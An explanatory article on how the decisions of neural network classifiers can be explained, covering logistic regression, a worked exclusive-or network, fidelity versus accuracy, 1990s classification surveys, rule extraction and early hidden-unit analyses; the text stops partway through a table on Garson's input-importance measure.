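# Explaining the decisions of neural network classifiers: the debate over interpretability and accuracy

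## What is a neural network classifier, and what would count as explaining its decision?

A neural network classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes using numerical weights learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Typical uses listed in Corbett-Clark's *Explanation from Neural Networks* (1998) include deciding whether to grant a client credit, diagnosing breast cancer and judging whether an aircraft engine is faulty. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about whether anyone can explain these programs' decisions, and whether anyone needs to if the decisions are accurate enough. They disagree partly because "explain" has meant several different things, and a network can be easy to explain in one sense and hard in another. A network small enough to work through by hand can illustrate the different senses.

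*Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification* (Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor, 1994) defines classification as assigning each new case to one of a set of classes fixed in advance, based on the case's observed attributes. One of its examples is a rule for classifying 150 iris flowers of three varieties. The rule classifies a flower as Setosa if its petal is shorter than 2.65 cm, as Virginica if the petal is longer than 4.95 cm or wider than 1.65 cm, and as Versicolor otherwise. It misclassifies three of the flowers.

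That score overstates how well the rule works, because the same 150 flowers were used to set the thresholds. The usual remedy is to split the data into a training set, which is used to build the classifier, and a test set, which is held back until the classifier is finished. Test accuracy is the share of test cases that the classifier gets right. Michie and colleagues warn that a classifier can fit its training set perfectly and still do badly on new cases.

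Anyone can understand the iris rule. A neural network computes its answer by arithmetic on weights, and whether people can understand those weights depends a good deal on how the network combines them.

### Logistic regression, a network without hidden units

The simplest neural classifier is one that statisticians know as logistic regression. With two inputs, x1 and x2, it multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant, and passes the total through an S-shaped function called the sigmoid:

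z = b + w1x1 + w2x2

p = s(z) = 1/(1 + e^-z)

The sigmoid s turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, s(−5) is 0.007, s(0) is 0.5 and s(5) is 0.993. The output p is the estimated probability that the case belongs to the class. The program predicts the class when p is above 0.5, which happens exactly when z is above 0. The decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, is therefore the set of points where z = 0. With two inputs, it is a straight line.

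The weights can be interpreted because z is the log-odds of the event. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p), and rearranging the sigmoid gives log(p/(1 − p)) = z. If x1 increases by one and x2 stays fixed, the log-odds change by w1, whatever their starting values.

UCLA's statistics help page *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?* works through an example of this with 200 students, some of them in an honors class. With the mathematics score as the only input, the fitted model is z = −9.79 + 0.156 × score. Each extra point multiplies the odds of being in the class by e^0.156, or about 1.17, at every score, but the change in probability varies. Going from 40 to 41 adds about half a percentage point, and going from 54 to 55 adds 2.7.

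This meaning is exact but narrower than it looks. *Simple Ways to Interpret Effects in Modeling Binary Data* (Agresti, Tarantola and Varriale, 2023) reports that many people, including some statisticians, mistake a ratio of odds for a ratio of probabilities. Odds can differ by a factor of nine when the probabilities differ by a factor of only about three. A weight also depends on which other inputs are in the model. In the UCLA example, the weight on mathematics drops from 0.156 to 0.123 once the model includes sex and reading score. Such a shift can occur because inputs are correlated, as mathematics and reading scores are, but Agresti and colleagues point out that in logistic regression a weight generally shifts even when the new input is uncorrelated with the old one.

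The more important limit for what follows is that the simple reading holds only while the inputs act separately. When UCLA includes the product of sex and mathematics score as a further input, each extra point in mathematics raises the log-odds by 0.13 for male students and 0.197 for female students, so mathematics no longer has a single effect. The statistician knows about this dependence because they included the product deliberately, but hidden units can create such dependences without anyone specifying them.

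### A network that computes "exactly one of two"

The multilayer perceptron, the standard neural classifier of the 1980s and 1990s, has one or more layers of hidden units between the inputs and the output, and nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit stands for. Each hidden unit takes its own weighted sum of its inputs, applies a sigmoid, and passes the result to the next layer.

Training runs the examples through the network and measures the squared difference between each output and the correct answer. Back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), then works backwards from the output to find how the error depends on each weight, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Training repeats these steps many times.

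The classic argument for hidden units uses exclusive-or, the function that puts a case in the class when exactly one of two inputs is on. Logistic regression cannot represent it. With both inputs off the answer must be no, so b < 0. With either one on it must be yes, so b + w1 > 0 and b + w2 > 0. With both on it must be no again, so b + w1 + w2 < 0. Adding the two conditions for "yes" gives 2b + w1 + w2 > 0, but adding the two for "no" gives 2b + w1 + w2 < 0, so no choice of b, w1 and w2 satisfies all four conditions.

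Two hidden units are enough to get round this:

h1 = s(10x1 + 10x2 − 5)

h2 = s(10x1 + 10x2 − 15)

y = s(10h1 − 20h2 − 5)

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.007 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.992 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.992 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.000 | no |

Switching x1 on raises the output from 0.007 to 0.992 when x2 is off, but lowers it from 0.992 to practically zero when x2 is on. No single weight shows that the effect of x1 depends on x2 in this way. Both weights leaving x1, for example, are +10 in either case. Multiplying the weights along each path from x1 to the output and adding the results doesn't show it either. The path through h1 gives +100 and the path through h2 gives −200, and the total of −100 suggests that x1 always counts against the class.

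The decision boundary is just as hard to see in the weights. If the inputs can take values between 0 and 1, the network predicts "yes" when x1 + x2 is between about 0.50 and 1.39, so the boundary is a pair of parallel lines. The figure 1.39 does not appear in the three formulas, and finding it requires solving an equation that involves all of them. According to Corbett-Clark, neural networks do not explain their classifications because the weights define the class boundaries only implicitly and are not easy to analyze.

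A person can still recover this network's rule by looking at the hidden units together and at what they do on actual inputs. The unit h1 is close to 1 when at least one input is on, and h2 is close to 1 only when both are. (Each is a small M-of-N rule, one that holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true.) The output unit combines them as "at least one, and not both". This is easier to see because a person chose the weights to make the rule recoverable. Other weights could compute the same rule differently. Rumelhart and colleagues give a version with a single hidden unit, which comes on when both inputs are on and cancels the effect of the direct connections from the inputs to the output.

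### What people have meant by an explanation

The most literal explanation of the decision on x1 = 1, x2 = 0 is the calculation itself. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can use the input and the weights to work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. A person with a calculator can easily do this for the small network. They could not do it for a network with thousands of weights or a tree with thousands of branches, which is one reason Lipton doubts that linear models and trees are inherently interpretable.

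Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability with 1,000 people in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. Participants ran small decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks by hand, on worksheets that needed only arithmetic, and then had to say what the model would answer if one input changed slightly. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, and they could not manage the largest networks. They did better on the trees and logistic regressions than on the networks, as most people in the field would have guessed. The number of operations varies from case to case even within one model. In one tree, one input took 17 operations and another took 32.

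It seems unclear how much understanding these tasks measure. The data were synthetic and the inputs were named with letters, so a participant could get every answer right and learn only that the sum was more than 0.5. Slack and colleagues themselves treat the ability to do these tasks as a minimum requirement for calling a model interpretable.

Lipton's other main test, decomposability, is closer to what people usually want. A model passes if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The iris rule passes, and so does a logistic regression on familiar inputs, subject to the cautions above. The two-input network also passes, once someone has worked out what h1 and h2 do. But even a linear model fails if its inputs are obscure, for instance because an engineer built them from dozens of raw measurements. "Decomposable" has since gained a second meaning. In *Interpretable and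 Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), it describes a model whose output is a sum, or some other composition, of contributions from single inputs or their interactions. "Exactly one of two" fits that definition only if the model includes a term for the interaction between the two inputs. The logistic regression had no such term, which is why it could not represent the rule. Both of Lipton's tests remain in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models by them and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

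A person might want a rule that covers all cases instead of the arithmetic, such as "yes when exactly one input is on." This rule is a global explanation, which means it describes the whole classifier, and it is complete for inputs that are either on or off. It does not mention hidden units, and someone could have found it by trying all four input combinations without looking inside the network.

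A local explanation covers one decision. For x1 = 1, x2 = 0, it might be that the answer was yes because x1 was on and x2 was off, and would have been no if x2 had been on too. This explanation is correct and probably more useful than a page of arithmetic. But x1 being on counted in favour of a yes only in this case, and does not when both inputs are on, so a collection of local explanations does not necessarily provide a global one.

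A person affected by a decision may want yet another kind of explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too poor. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how they were used, and to challenge the result (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, so simulatability alone would not satisfy the court. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome, which is a local explanation.

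However, even a perfect local explanation may not justify a decision. If a classifier rejected someone because of their postcode, saying so would explain the decision completely without defending it. Lipton makes the related demand that explanations under European law should rest on claims that someone could disprove, and that there should be a way to change the decision if someone does.

Finally, some people have little interest in the classifier itself and hope to learn something about the world from it. A medical researcher who finds a large weight on some input may take it as a clue to a cause. The readable weights of a linear model can mislead this researcher as badly as unreadable ones. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. Each weight would correctly describe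 its own model, but finding out how vaccination actually affects the risk requires evidence from outside the model.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Anyone who explains a network with a separate rule needs to check both the rule's accuracy, which is how often it gives the correct class, and its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same class as the network, whether or not that class is correct. People easily confuse the two because they are close when the network is very accurate.

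Suppose there are two classes and 100 test cases, and the network is right about 90 of them. Consider three candidate rules:

| Rule | Agrees with the network (fidelity) | Correct (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the network in every case | 100 | 90 |
| Gives the true class in every case | 90 | 100 |
| Is wrong about ten cases, all of which the network gets right | 80 | 90 |

The flawless rule in the middle row would be the best classifier to use, but it is a poor guide to the network. It disagrees with the network in exactly the ten cases the network gets wrong, which are the cases people are most likely to ask about. The bottom rule is as accurate as the network but disagrees with it one time in five. Reporting that an explanation is "90% accurate" therefore doesn't show how well it describes the network.

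Recent studies with people make the same distinction. "Simulatability" now often describes explanations rather than models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how much an explanation helps a person or program predict the model's outputs. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), participants had to name the bird in a picture, and an answer counted as a successful simulation if it matched the model's answer, even when the model was wrong.

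Agreement on outputs is a fairly weak standard. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses "fidelity" for a stricter one, agreement with the mechanism by which the model reached its prediction. This is much harder to establish, as an experiment with the exclusive-or problem shows. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each until it computed exclusive-or perfectly. They listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output, and ran each one on its own. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's answers without error. For each, they looked for ways to read the units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fit the units' actual values. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, over 45,000 altogether, and most contradicted one another.

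These were toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues allow that the surplus may not matter to someone who only needs to predict or control what a network does. It matters more to someone who wants to know how the network got its answer. "At least one, and not both" was the obvious reading of the hand-built network above because the person who chose its weights had that reading in mind, but nobody chooses the weights of a trained network.

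## How did the early surveys of classification frame the question?

Surveys of classification in the 1990s differed considerably on what to require of a classifier. Some writers would not accept one until a person could understand it. Others gave only a paragraph to the fact that neural networks could not explain their decisions, and one long review hardly mentioned it. The writers were mostly discussing the same programs, but they had different users in mind.

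### Comprehensibility as one item on a list

StatLog was a European Community project that ran about 20 classification procedures on about 20 datasets to test how well each met the needs of industry. Michie and colleagues edited the 1994 book that reports the results, which is also the source of the iris rule. They sort the procedures into three traditions with different aims. Statisticians start from an explicit probability model and usually assume that a statistician will choose and transform the variables. Machine learning, which in this book means mainly decision trees and rules, aims for classifiers that people can easily understand and that give some insight into the decision. Neural networks, like machine learning, are meant to imitate human intelligence, but at a more "unconscious" level, and the editors conclude that networks therefore cannot make what they have learned transparent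 to the user.

The editors state this conclusion in half a sentence of the introduction and give no evidence for it there. StatLog was not set up to test it.

The next chapter, by R. J. Henery, is more practical and lists comprehensibility as one of four issues for anyone choosing a classifier, along with accuracy, speed and the time it takes to learn. Any of these can outweigh another. For reading postcodes, for instance, a classifier that is 90% accurate may be preferable to one that is 95% accurate if it is 100 times faster.

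Henery gives two reasons for wanting a classification procedure to be comprehensible. The first is that people who have to apply the procedure themselves will make mistakes unless it is easy to follow. The second is that people have to believe the system. Henery's example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where automatic devices supposedly recommended a shutdown and the operators did not act because they thought the recommendation was unfounded. (In fact, the reactor shut down automatically, and the operators then cut back emergency cooling that had also started automatically.) A short rule would meet the first need but may not meet the second, because an operator can follow a rule and still think it is wrong about a particular case.

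In another of Henery's examples, a bank manager has a rule of thumb, to lend only to people who already hold an account, and knows that it usually works. If a new automated procedure gives credit mostly to people without accounts, the manager has a reason to check it, even without an explanation of how it works.

### "Mental fit"

In Chapter 5, Cao Feng and Donald Michie demand much more. They write that a classifier needs "mental fit" as much as it needs to fit the data, and that it should be an explicit concept, "meaningful to humans and evaluable in the head". Being "evaluable in the head" is close to what Lipton later called simulatability, but being "meaningful to humans" requires more than that a person can do the calculation. Feng and Michie also treat mental fit as a requirement, writing that people in machine learning do not ordinarily accept a classifier that lacks it, however accurate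 it is.

Their main example is a 1980 experiment by Michalski and Chilausky on soybean diseases. A program learned rules from 290 records, each listing a plant's 35 attributes and its confirmed disease, one of 15. One of the rules diagnoses charcoal rot if leaf malformation is absent, the stem is abnormal and the internal discoloration is black. On about 340 new cases, the learned rules were markedly more accurate than soybean experts' best rules. The plant pathologist on the project eventually adopted the learned rules in place of his own. His decision is good evidence of mental fit, although it comes from only one expert, who had worked on the project.

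Feng and Michie prefer logical combinations of attributes to arithmetical ones, and they give another example in which vertebrates are classified by breeding ground and skin covering. Breeding in the sea suggests a fish and bare skin suggests an amphibian, but an animal with both attributes is a mammal, such as a whale. The effect of each attribute depends on the other, as in the exclusive-or network, but the rule "bare skin and breeds in the sea, therefore mammal" is easy to understand. The interaction in the network was obscure because the network represented it as sums of weighted inputs.

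Their other main example is KARDIO, a system for interpreting electrocardiograms. Feng and Michie report that commercial statistical systems were right 80% to 90% of the time and that KARDIO did better, but they most value its ability to support its decisions with insight into causes. It could do this because its builders had generated all of its training data from a logical model of the heart, which already included the causes. A program that learned only from patients' records would not have had that information.

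Michie had already turned this attitude into a scale in 1988, when he proposed three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if it uses sample data to improve its performance on later data. It meets the strong criterion if it can also communicate what it has learned in explicit symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion also requires the symbolic form to be operationally effective, so that a person who studies it can use it to do the task.

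An ordinary multilayer perceptron meets only the weak criterion, because its weights are explicit but are not a symbolic statement of what it has learned. The soybean rules meet the strong criterion and probably the ultra-strong one, since an expert adopted them. Confirming the latter would require testing whether people classify better with the rules than without them, which accuracy on a test set doesn't show.

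Feng and Michie warn that StatLog did not always respect mental fit, and that the book sometimes uses the phrase "machine learning" only "by courtesy and convenience". The project's design made this hard to avoid. StatLog distributed the datasets and ran each procedure on them more or less automatically. The editors admit that this was somewhat contrived, because in a real application the person building a classifier would go back and forth with a subject expert. Anyone with the test set can compute an error rate, but judging whether a set of rules makes sense to specialists, such as plant pathologists, takes expertise in the subject.

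### The statisticians' black box

While StatLog was under way, statisticians were writing their own reviews of neural networks. In *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks*, Dybowski and Gant (2001) count Brian Ripley's 1993 review and Cheng and Titterington's 1994 review among the first works to treat networks as part of statistics. A recurring theme of this literature is that many networks resemble or are identical to existing statistical methods. For example, a network without hidden units is logistic regression, and a network with one hidden layer closely resembles projection pursuit regression, which adds up several curves, each fitted to a different weighted sum of the inputs.

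If a neural network is just another statistical method, the natural question is when it is worth using. Dybowski and Gant mention the usual considerations, such as whether there are enough data and whether a standard method would do as well. In this literature, the lack of an explanation tends to appear as one more consideration.

In a chapter on survival analysis in the same book, Brian Ripley and Ruth Ripley call neural networks "black-box" methods that may predict outcomes very well but cannot explain a diagnosis or prognosis. They note that some other modern methods can provide explanations, and suggest, in a single sentence, fitting one of these to the network's predictions. This is the basic idea of the pedagogical methods of rule extraction, which treat the network as a teacher. They add that it is hard to build an expert's qualitative knowledge into a network. They compare networks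 to powerful cars, which are difficult to drive well, and advise that many users may do better with simpler statistical tools.

In another chapter, Porto and Fogel take the complaint that networks are black boxes somewhat more seriously. They call it a reasonable objection and say that it seems difficult to trust the results of such a device. They propose keeping networks small. They favor evolutionary training, which repeatedly mutates a population of networks and keeps the best ones, because they expect it to find a good small network when back-propagation would get stuck and need a larger one.

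Porto and Fogel describe a small neural network for diagnosing breast cancer. It has two hidden units and nine inputs, such as clump thickness and uniformity of cell size. The researchers trained it on 400 cases and tested it on 283 others, and over 16 trials the best networks had a mean test accuracy of 98.05%. Porto and Fogel write that simpler models like this should be easier to explain, but they report this one's accuracy without explaining its decisions. With two hidden units and about 20 weights, it is not much bigger than the exclusive-or network, and someone could at least have tried to find out what the two units responded to.

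### A probability instead of a reason

Zhang (2000), in *Neural Networks for Classification*, reviewed the field for an engineering journal and focused on the multilayer perceptron. The review has main sections on how networks relate to traditional classifiers, generalization (how well a classifier does on new cases), choosing inputs and the consequences of different errors, but no section on explanation.

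Zhang does interpret the output of a network, however. Suppose that among all cases with certain inputs, a share p belong to the class, and that training codes these as 1 and the rest as 0. If the network outputs a for these inputs, its average squared error on them is

p(1 − a)^2 + (1 − p)a^2 = (a − p)^2 + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on a, so the error is smallest when a = p. A network trained to minimize squared error therefore estimates the probability that a case belongs to the class. Zhang calls this an estimate because training may stop short of the best weights, the network's structure may be unsuitable, and data are always limited.

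Probabilities are useful because some errors are worse than others. Suppose that failing to treat a sick patient is ten times as bad as treating a healthy one. If p is the probability that the patient is sick, treatment is worthwhile whenever 10p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%). If a network outputs 0.2, the doctor can decide to treat, even though 0.2 is well below 0.5 and the doctor has no idea how the network produced it. Zhang complains that few studies of neural classifiers take these differences between errors into account, and that a classifier which merely minimizes the number of errors may be useless when some are much worse than others.

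This is a reasonable way to use a classifier without explaining it, as long as the recorded inputs are all there is to know. It works less well when the doctor knows something the inputs don't include. If a faulty instrument produced one of the patient's test results, the doctor needs to know how much that result contributed to the probability of 0.2, which the probability alone doesn't show.

Zhang also describes several measures of how much each input matters. People now often use measures like these as explanations, but Zhang discusses them only as ways to decide which inputs to keep. One of them, the pseudo weight, is the sum over paths that gave a misleading −100 for x1 in the exclusive-or network. The minus sign doesn't matter when selecting inputs, because −100 is far enough from zero to justify keeping x1. Zhang's main criticism of the selection methods is that they are heuristic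 and lack rigorous statistical tests to justify adding or removing an input.

The review also covers ensembles at length. These combine several networks by averaging their outputs or taking a vote, and they often classify new cases better than a single network. But anyone who wants to understand the result has to examine several sets of weights instead of one, a drawback that Zhang does not discuss.

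The review comes closest to the subject in one sentence of its conclusion, where Zhang writes that researchers have gained numerous insights into how networks perform classification and other tasks. Zhang cites *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, by Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), and a 1998 review of rule extraction discussed below, but doesn't say what the insights were. The review had room for 196 references, and Zhang believed that it covered the most important aspects of neural classification.

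Zhang calls the review selective, so leaving out the question of how to explain a network's decisions doesn't amount to arguing that it is unimportant. Still, bankruptcy prediction, credit scoring and medical diagnosis are among the first applications Zhang lists, and someone turned down for a loan might well want to know why. A newcomer who relied on this survey would have learned a lot about making networks accurate but almost nothing about explaining their decisions.

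### Explanation as the subject

By then there was a separate literature on getting knowledge out of trained networks. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) gives two reasons for doing this. Networks cannot explain how they get from an input to an output, which is a drawback in real applications, and their hidden units may contain interesting representations of the problem. Extraction might also help people build expert systems, which are programs that reason with rules. Getting those rules by interviewing human experts was slow and difficult. If a network could learn the task from examples, perhaps people could extract the rules from it instead.

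Baron grouped the work by what researchers extracted: the meaning of a hidden unit, a set of rules, a simple machine for recognizing strings of symbols, or figures showing how sensitive the output was to each input. Baron found the early studies of hidden units promising but specific to the problems they examined. Experts had judged some of the extracted rules reasonable, but measuring the quality of a set of rules remained difficult.

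The following year, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, set out a way to do it. They begin by claiming that trained networks may never realize their full potential without some ability to explain themselves. One reason they give is that users are more likely to accept a system that can explain itself. They also hoped that explanations would allow networks to be used in safety-critical work, help engineers verify software that contained them, and warn users when a network would generalize badly. They shared Baron's interest in supplying rules to expert systems, and thought that extracted rules might also reveal unsuspected relationships in the data.

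Some of this framing came from expert systems research, where a program could justify its advice by showing the user the rules it had applied. People with this background saw a network that gave only an answer as a step backwards. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* cites a 1977 paper on rules for a consultation program and several 1989 works on explanation and dialogue.

Andrews and colleagues sorted the extraction methods by five criteria, and the exclusive-or network can illustrate most of them:

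| Criterion | What it describes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive power | The form the rules take | "x1 on and x2 off, or x2 on and x1 off", or else "at least one, and not both" |
| Translucency | How far the method looks inside the network | Reading h1 and h2, or only trying inputs and noting the answers |
| Training regime | Whether the network needs special training | A method might need hidden units that stay close to 0 or 1, as h1 and h2 do |
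| Rule quality | How good the extracted rules are | "Exactly one input is on" agrees with the network in all four cases |
| Complexity | How much work extraction takes | Trying every on-off combination takes 4 trials for 2 inputs and over a billion for 30 |

Later writers vary the list slightly. Włodzisław Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* includes a sixth item, the treatment of linguistic variables (values expressed in words, such as "tall"). Others call the training criterion "portability". *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) divides methods on this point into constrained ones, which require a modified network or special training, and unconstrained ones, which work on a network as it is. The difference matters in practice because a constrained method doesn't help someone who already has a network and wants to know what it does.

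*Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) calls translucency the most important of the five because it determines the whole approach. Decompositional methods turn individual hidden and output units into rules, while pedagogical methods learn rules from the network's answers alone. Andrews and colleagues called a third group "eclectic". *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) quotes them as saying that these methods use knowledge of the network's architecture or weights to help an algorithm that learns symbolic rules.

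### What makes an extracted rule good

Andrews and colleagues listed accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility as aspects of rule quality. Accuracy is agreement with the correct class, and fidelity is agreement with the network. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) uses their definition of consistency, which is that rules extracted after different training sessions of the network should classify the test cases in the same way, even if the rules are worded differently.

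Consistency can conflict with fidelity. Suppose two training sessions produce two networks that each classify 90 of the same 100 test cases correctly, and a method extracts rules that copy each network perfectly. If there are two classes and the networks make their mistakes on different cases, the two sets of rules disagree about 20 cases. The method then has perfect fidelity but only 80% consistency, because the networks themselves disagree. Such disagreement is plausible, since Zhang cites Leo Breiman's finding that small changes in the training sample can cause large changes in a network's test results.

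How much this matters depends on why someone wants the rules. A person who is accountable for one network's decisions needs rules that match that network, including whatever it picked up by chance in training. A plant pathologist who wants to learn about soybean disease should worry if the rules change whenever someone retrains the network.

Comprehensibility is the criterion closest to mental fit, but Andrews and colleagues defined it much more narrowly, as the number of rules and the number of conditions in each rule. Anyone can count these without consulting an expert, which is an advantage over mental fit. But a rule about black discoloration in the stem counts the same as an equally short rule about an obscure ratio of measurements, so a classifier could score well and still not be meaningful to anybody.

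The number of rules also depends on their form. "At least three of these five symptoms" is a single M-of-N rule. Written as ordinary if-then rules, it becomes ten, one for each way of choosing three symptoms out of five. The knowledge is the same, but the measured comprehensibility is very different. This supports a criticism in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), which finds the 1995 classification complex because its criteria overlap, and gives as an example the strong dependence between expressive power and rule quality. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* adds that what counts as a small enough set of rules is hard to quantify and differs between experts and lay people. So the size of a rule set measures comprehensibility only for a particular reader, and the four criteria do not specify one.

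The same group revised its scheme over the next few years. *The truth is in there* (Tickle, Golea and colleagues, 1997) describes the lack of explanations as a recognized obstacle to wider use of networks. It notes that a network may be unable to explain how it reached a specific decision or to explain everything it has learned, which is the distinction between local and global explanations. The 1995 criteria deal mainly with global explanations, since they grade a set of rules as a whole, and a set with high average fidelity can still be wrong about a particular decision.

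Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, observe that most work until then had extracted rules from feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. They extend the taxonomy to other kinds of network, including recurrent ones, which feed some of their results back in as inputs, and to forms of explanation other than rules. They also list open research problems, including the lack of a consistent theory behind the scattered experimental results.

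The book for medical readers includes another review, of about 40 pages, by Andrews, Tickle and Diederich. It directly follows the Ripleys' chapter, so a clinician who had read the Ripleys' one paragraph on the black-box problem could have gone straight on to a whole chapter about it.

In these surveys, the people who insisted on explanations mostly had ties to expert systems or symbolic machine learning, where programs were often meant to produce rules for people to use. The Ripleys treated the lack of explanations as a drawback to be weighed against good predictions, and Zhang barely mentioned it. But some neural network researchers did care about explanations. The 1997 paper by Tickle and colleagues, for example, came from a neurocomputing research center at the Queensland University of Technology. And people in machine learning didn't always meet their own standard, as Feng and Michie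 admitted about StatLog.

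## What can be learned by looking at the weights and hidden units?

Several of the researchers who first trained networks by back-propagation also tried to find out what the hidden units had learned, and often succeeded, at least in part. They worked by hand, on one network at a time. Others wanted a formula that would turn any network's weights into a score for each input. The formulas were much quicker to use, but it is less clear what the scores mean.

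### Hidden units that people could interpret

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people and identical structures. The network received a person and one of 12 relationships, and had to switch on the output unit for each correct relative. Given Colin and "aunt", for example, it had to switch on two units, because Colin has two aunts. The trees contain 104 such facts, and Hinton used 100 for training and four for testing.

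Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that any two people were alike. But the 24 input units fed into only six hidden units, which forced the network to describe each person with six numbers. This is a distributed representation, which spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts.

Hinton could tell what some of the six units did from their incoming weights. One mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another coded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. The training facts did not include generations or branches. No unit coded the person's sex, because a relationship such as "aunt" already determines the sex of the answer, regardless of the person. One of the hidden units for relationships did represent the sex of the answer.

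The weights were unusually easy to read here. Only one of the 24 person units is on at a time, so a hidden unit's total input is one weight plus a constant. Its 24 incoming weights therefore amount to a list of its responses to the 24 people. In the exclusive-or network, by contrast, both inputs can be on together, so no single weight gives a hidden unit's response to that case. Hinton also deliberately made the weights easier to read by shrinking each one by 0.2% after every training step. With this "weight decay", a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. It also helped that the person reading the weights knew the family trees, and so knew which features to look for.

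The features seem to have helped the network. It was trained twice, starting from different random weights, and got all four test facts right in one run and three of the four in the other. The test was very small, but a network that had only learned which people tend to appear together would have done badly on it.

Hinton suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active instead of claiming that its activity means a person is old. This avoids arguments about whether the network really understands age.

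NETtalk, which converts English text to speech sounds, was much larger. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) describe how it takes seven letters at a time and classifies the sound of the middle one. The version they analyzed had 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights, and they had trained it until it got 95% of the sounds right in a list of 1,000 common words.

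Sejnowski and Rosenberg found single hidden units harder to interpret. One responded only to vowels, and a few others had equally clear roles, but most were involved in several regularities at once. So they studied the pattern of activity across all the hidden units. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, they averaged the activity of every hidden unit, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. They then used a standard clustering method, which merges the most similar lists into groups, and the groups into larger groups.

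The clusters separated vowels from consonants completely. Among the vowels, the next most important factor was the letter, while the consonants grouped more by how similar they sounded.

The split between vowels and consonants probably came in part from the researchers' choice of output units. These units stood for features of articulation, and the codes for vowels and consonants have little in common, so the hidden units had to produce very different outputs for the two. The finer structure seems more informative, since nobody designed the network to organize vowels by spelling and consonants by sound.

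R. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski studied a more typical classification problem in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets* (1988). Their network had to decide whether a sonar signal had bounced off a metal cylinder or a roughly cylindrical rock. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes that accompany the dataset, lists 208 returns, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from rocks. Each consisted of 60 numbers, one for the energy in each frequency band. The transmitted signal rose in pitch, so the higher bands also covered later moments.

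Hidden units clearly improved accuracy. When Gorman and Sejnowski balanced the training and test sets for the angle of the target, test accuracy was 73.1% without hidden units, 87.6% with three and 90.4% with 12. Someone who wanted a more interpretable network could therefore have used three hidden units instead of 12 and lost about three percentage points of accuracy.

To interpret the hidden units, Gorman and Sejnowski looked for features of the signal in the pattern of weights from the 60 inputs. The features they found were similar to those that human listeners reported using. This similarity is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it might appear, because people's reports of how they recognize a sound may be wrong, and deciding whether a pattern of 60 weights resembles a verbal description takes some judgment. Three trained listeners classified between 88% and 97% of the returns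 correctly, but according to the notes, they may have used information in the raw signal that the 60 numbers do not preserve.

### One score per input

Most people who used neural networks in medicine or business were not going to study hidden units this closely, but they wanted to know which familiar inputs, such as age or income, mattered. Zhang describes several ways to score how much each input matters.

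The simplest measure of an input's importance is the sum of the absolute values of the weights leaving it. In the exclusive-or network this gives 20 for each input, because each has two outgoing weights of +10. As Zhang notes, the measure ignores the weights from the hidden units to the output. An input could score highly because of its large weight to a hidden unit that has almost no influence on the output.

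The sum of weight products, which gave −100 for x1 in the exclusive-or network, fixes this by including the weight from each hidden unit to the output.

G. David Garson proposed a different fix in 1991, which has four steps:

1. For each hidden unit, divide the absolute weight from each input by the total for all inputs. This gives each input a share of that unit.
2. Multiply the share by the absolute weight from the hidden unit to the output.
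3. Add up the results for each input over all hidden units.
4. Divide by the grand total, so that the scores of all the inputs add up to 100%.

In the exclusive-or network, the weights from h1 and h2 to the output are +10 and −20. Garson's calculation for x1 is:

| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the hidden unit | 10/20 = 0.5 | 10/20 = 0.5 | |
| Share × absolute output weight | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 15 |

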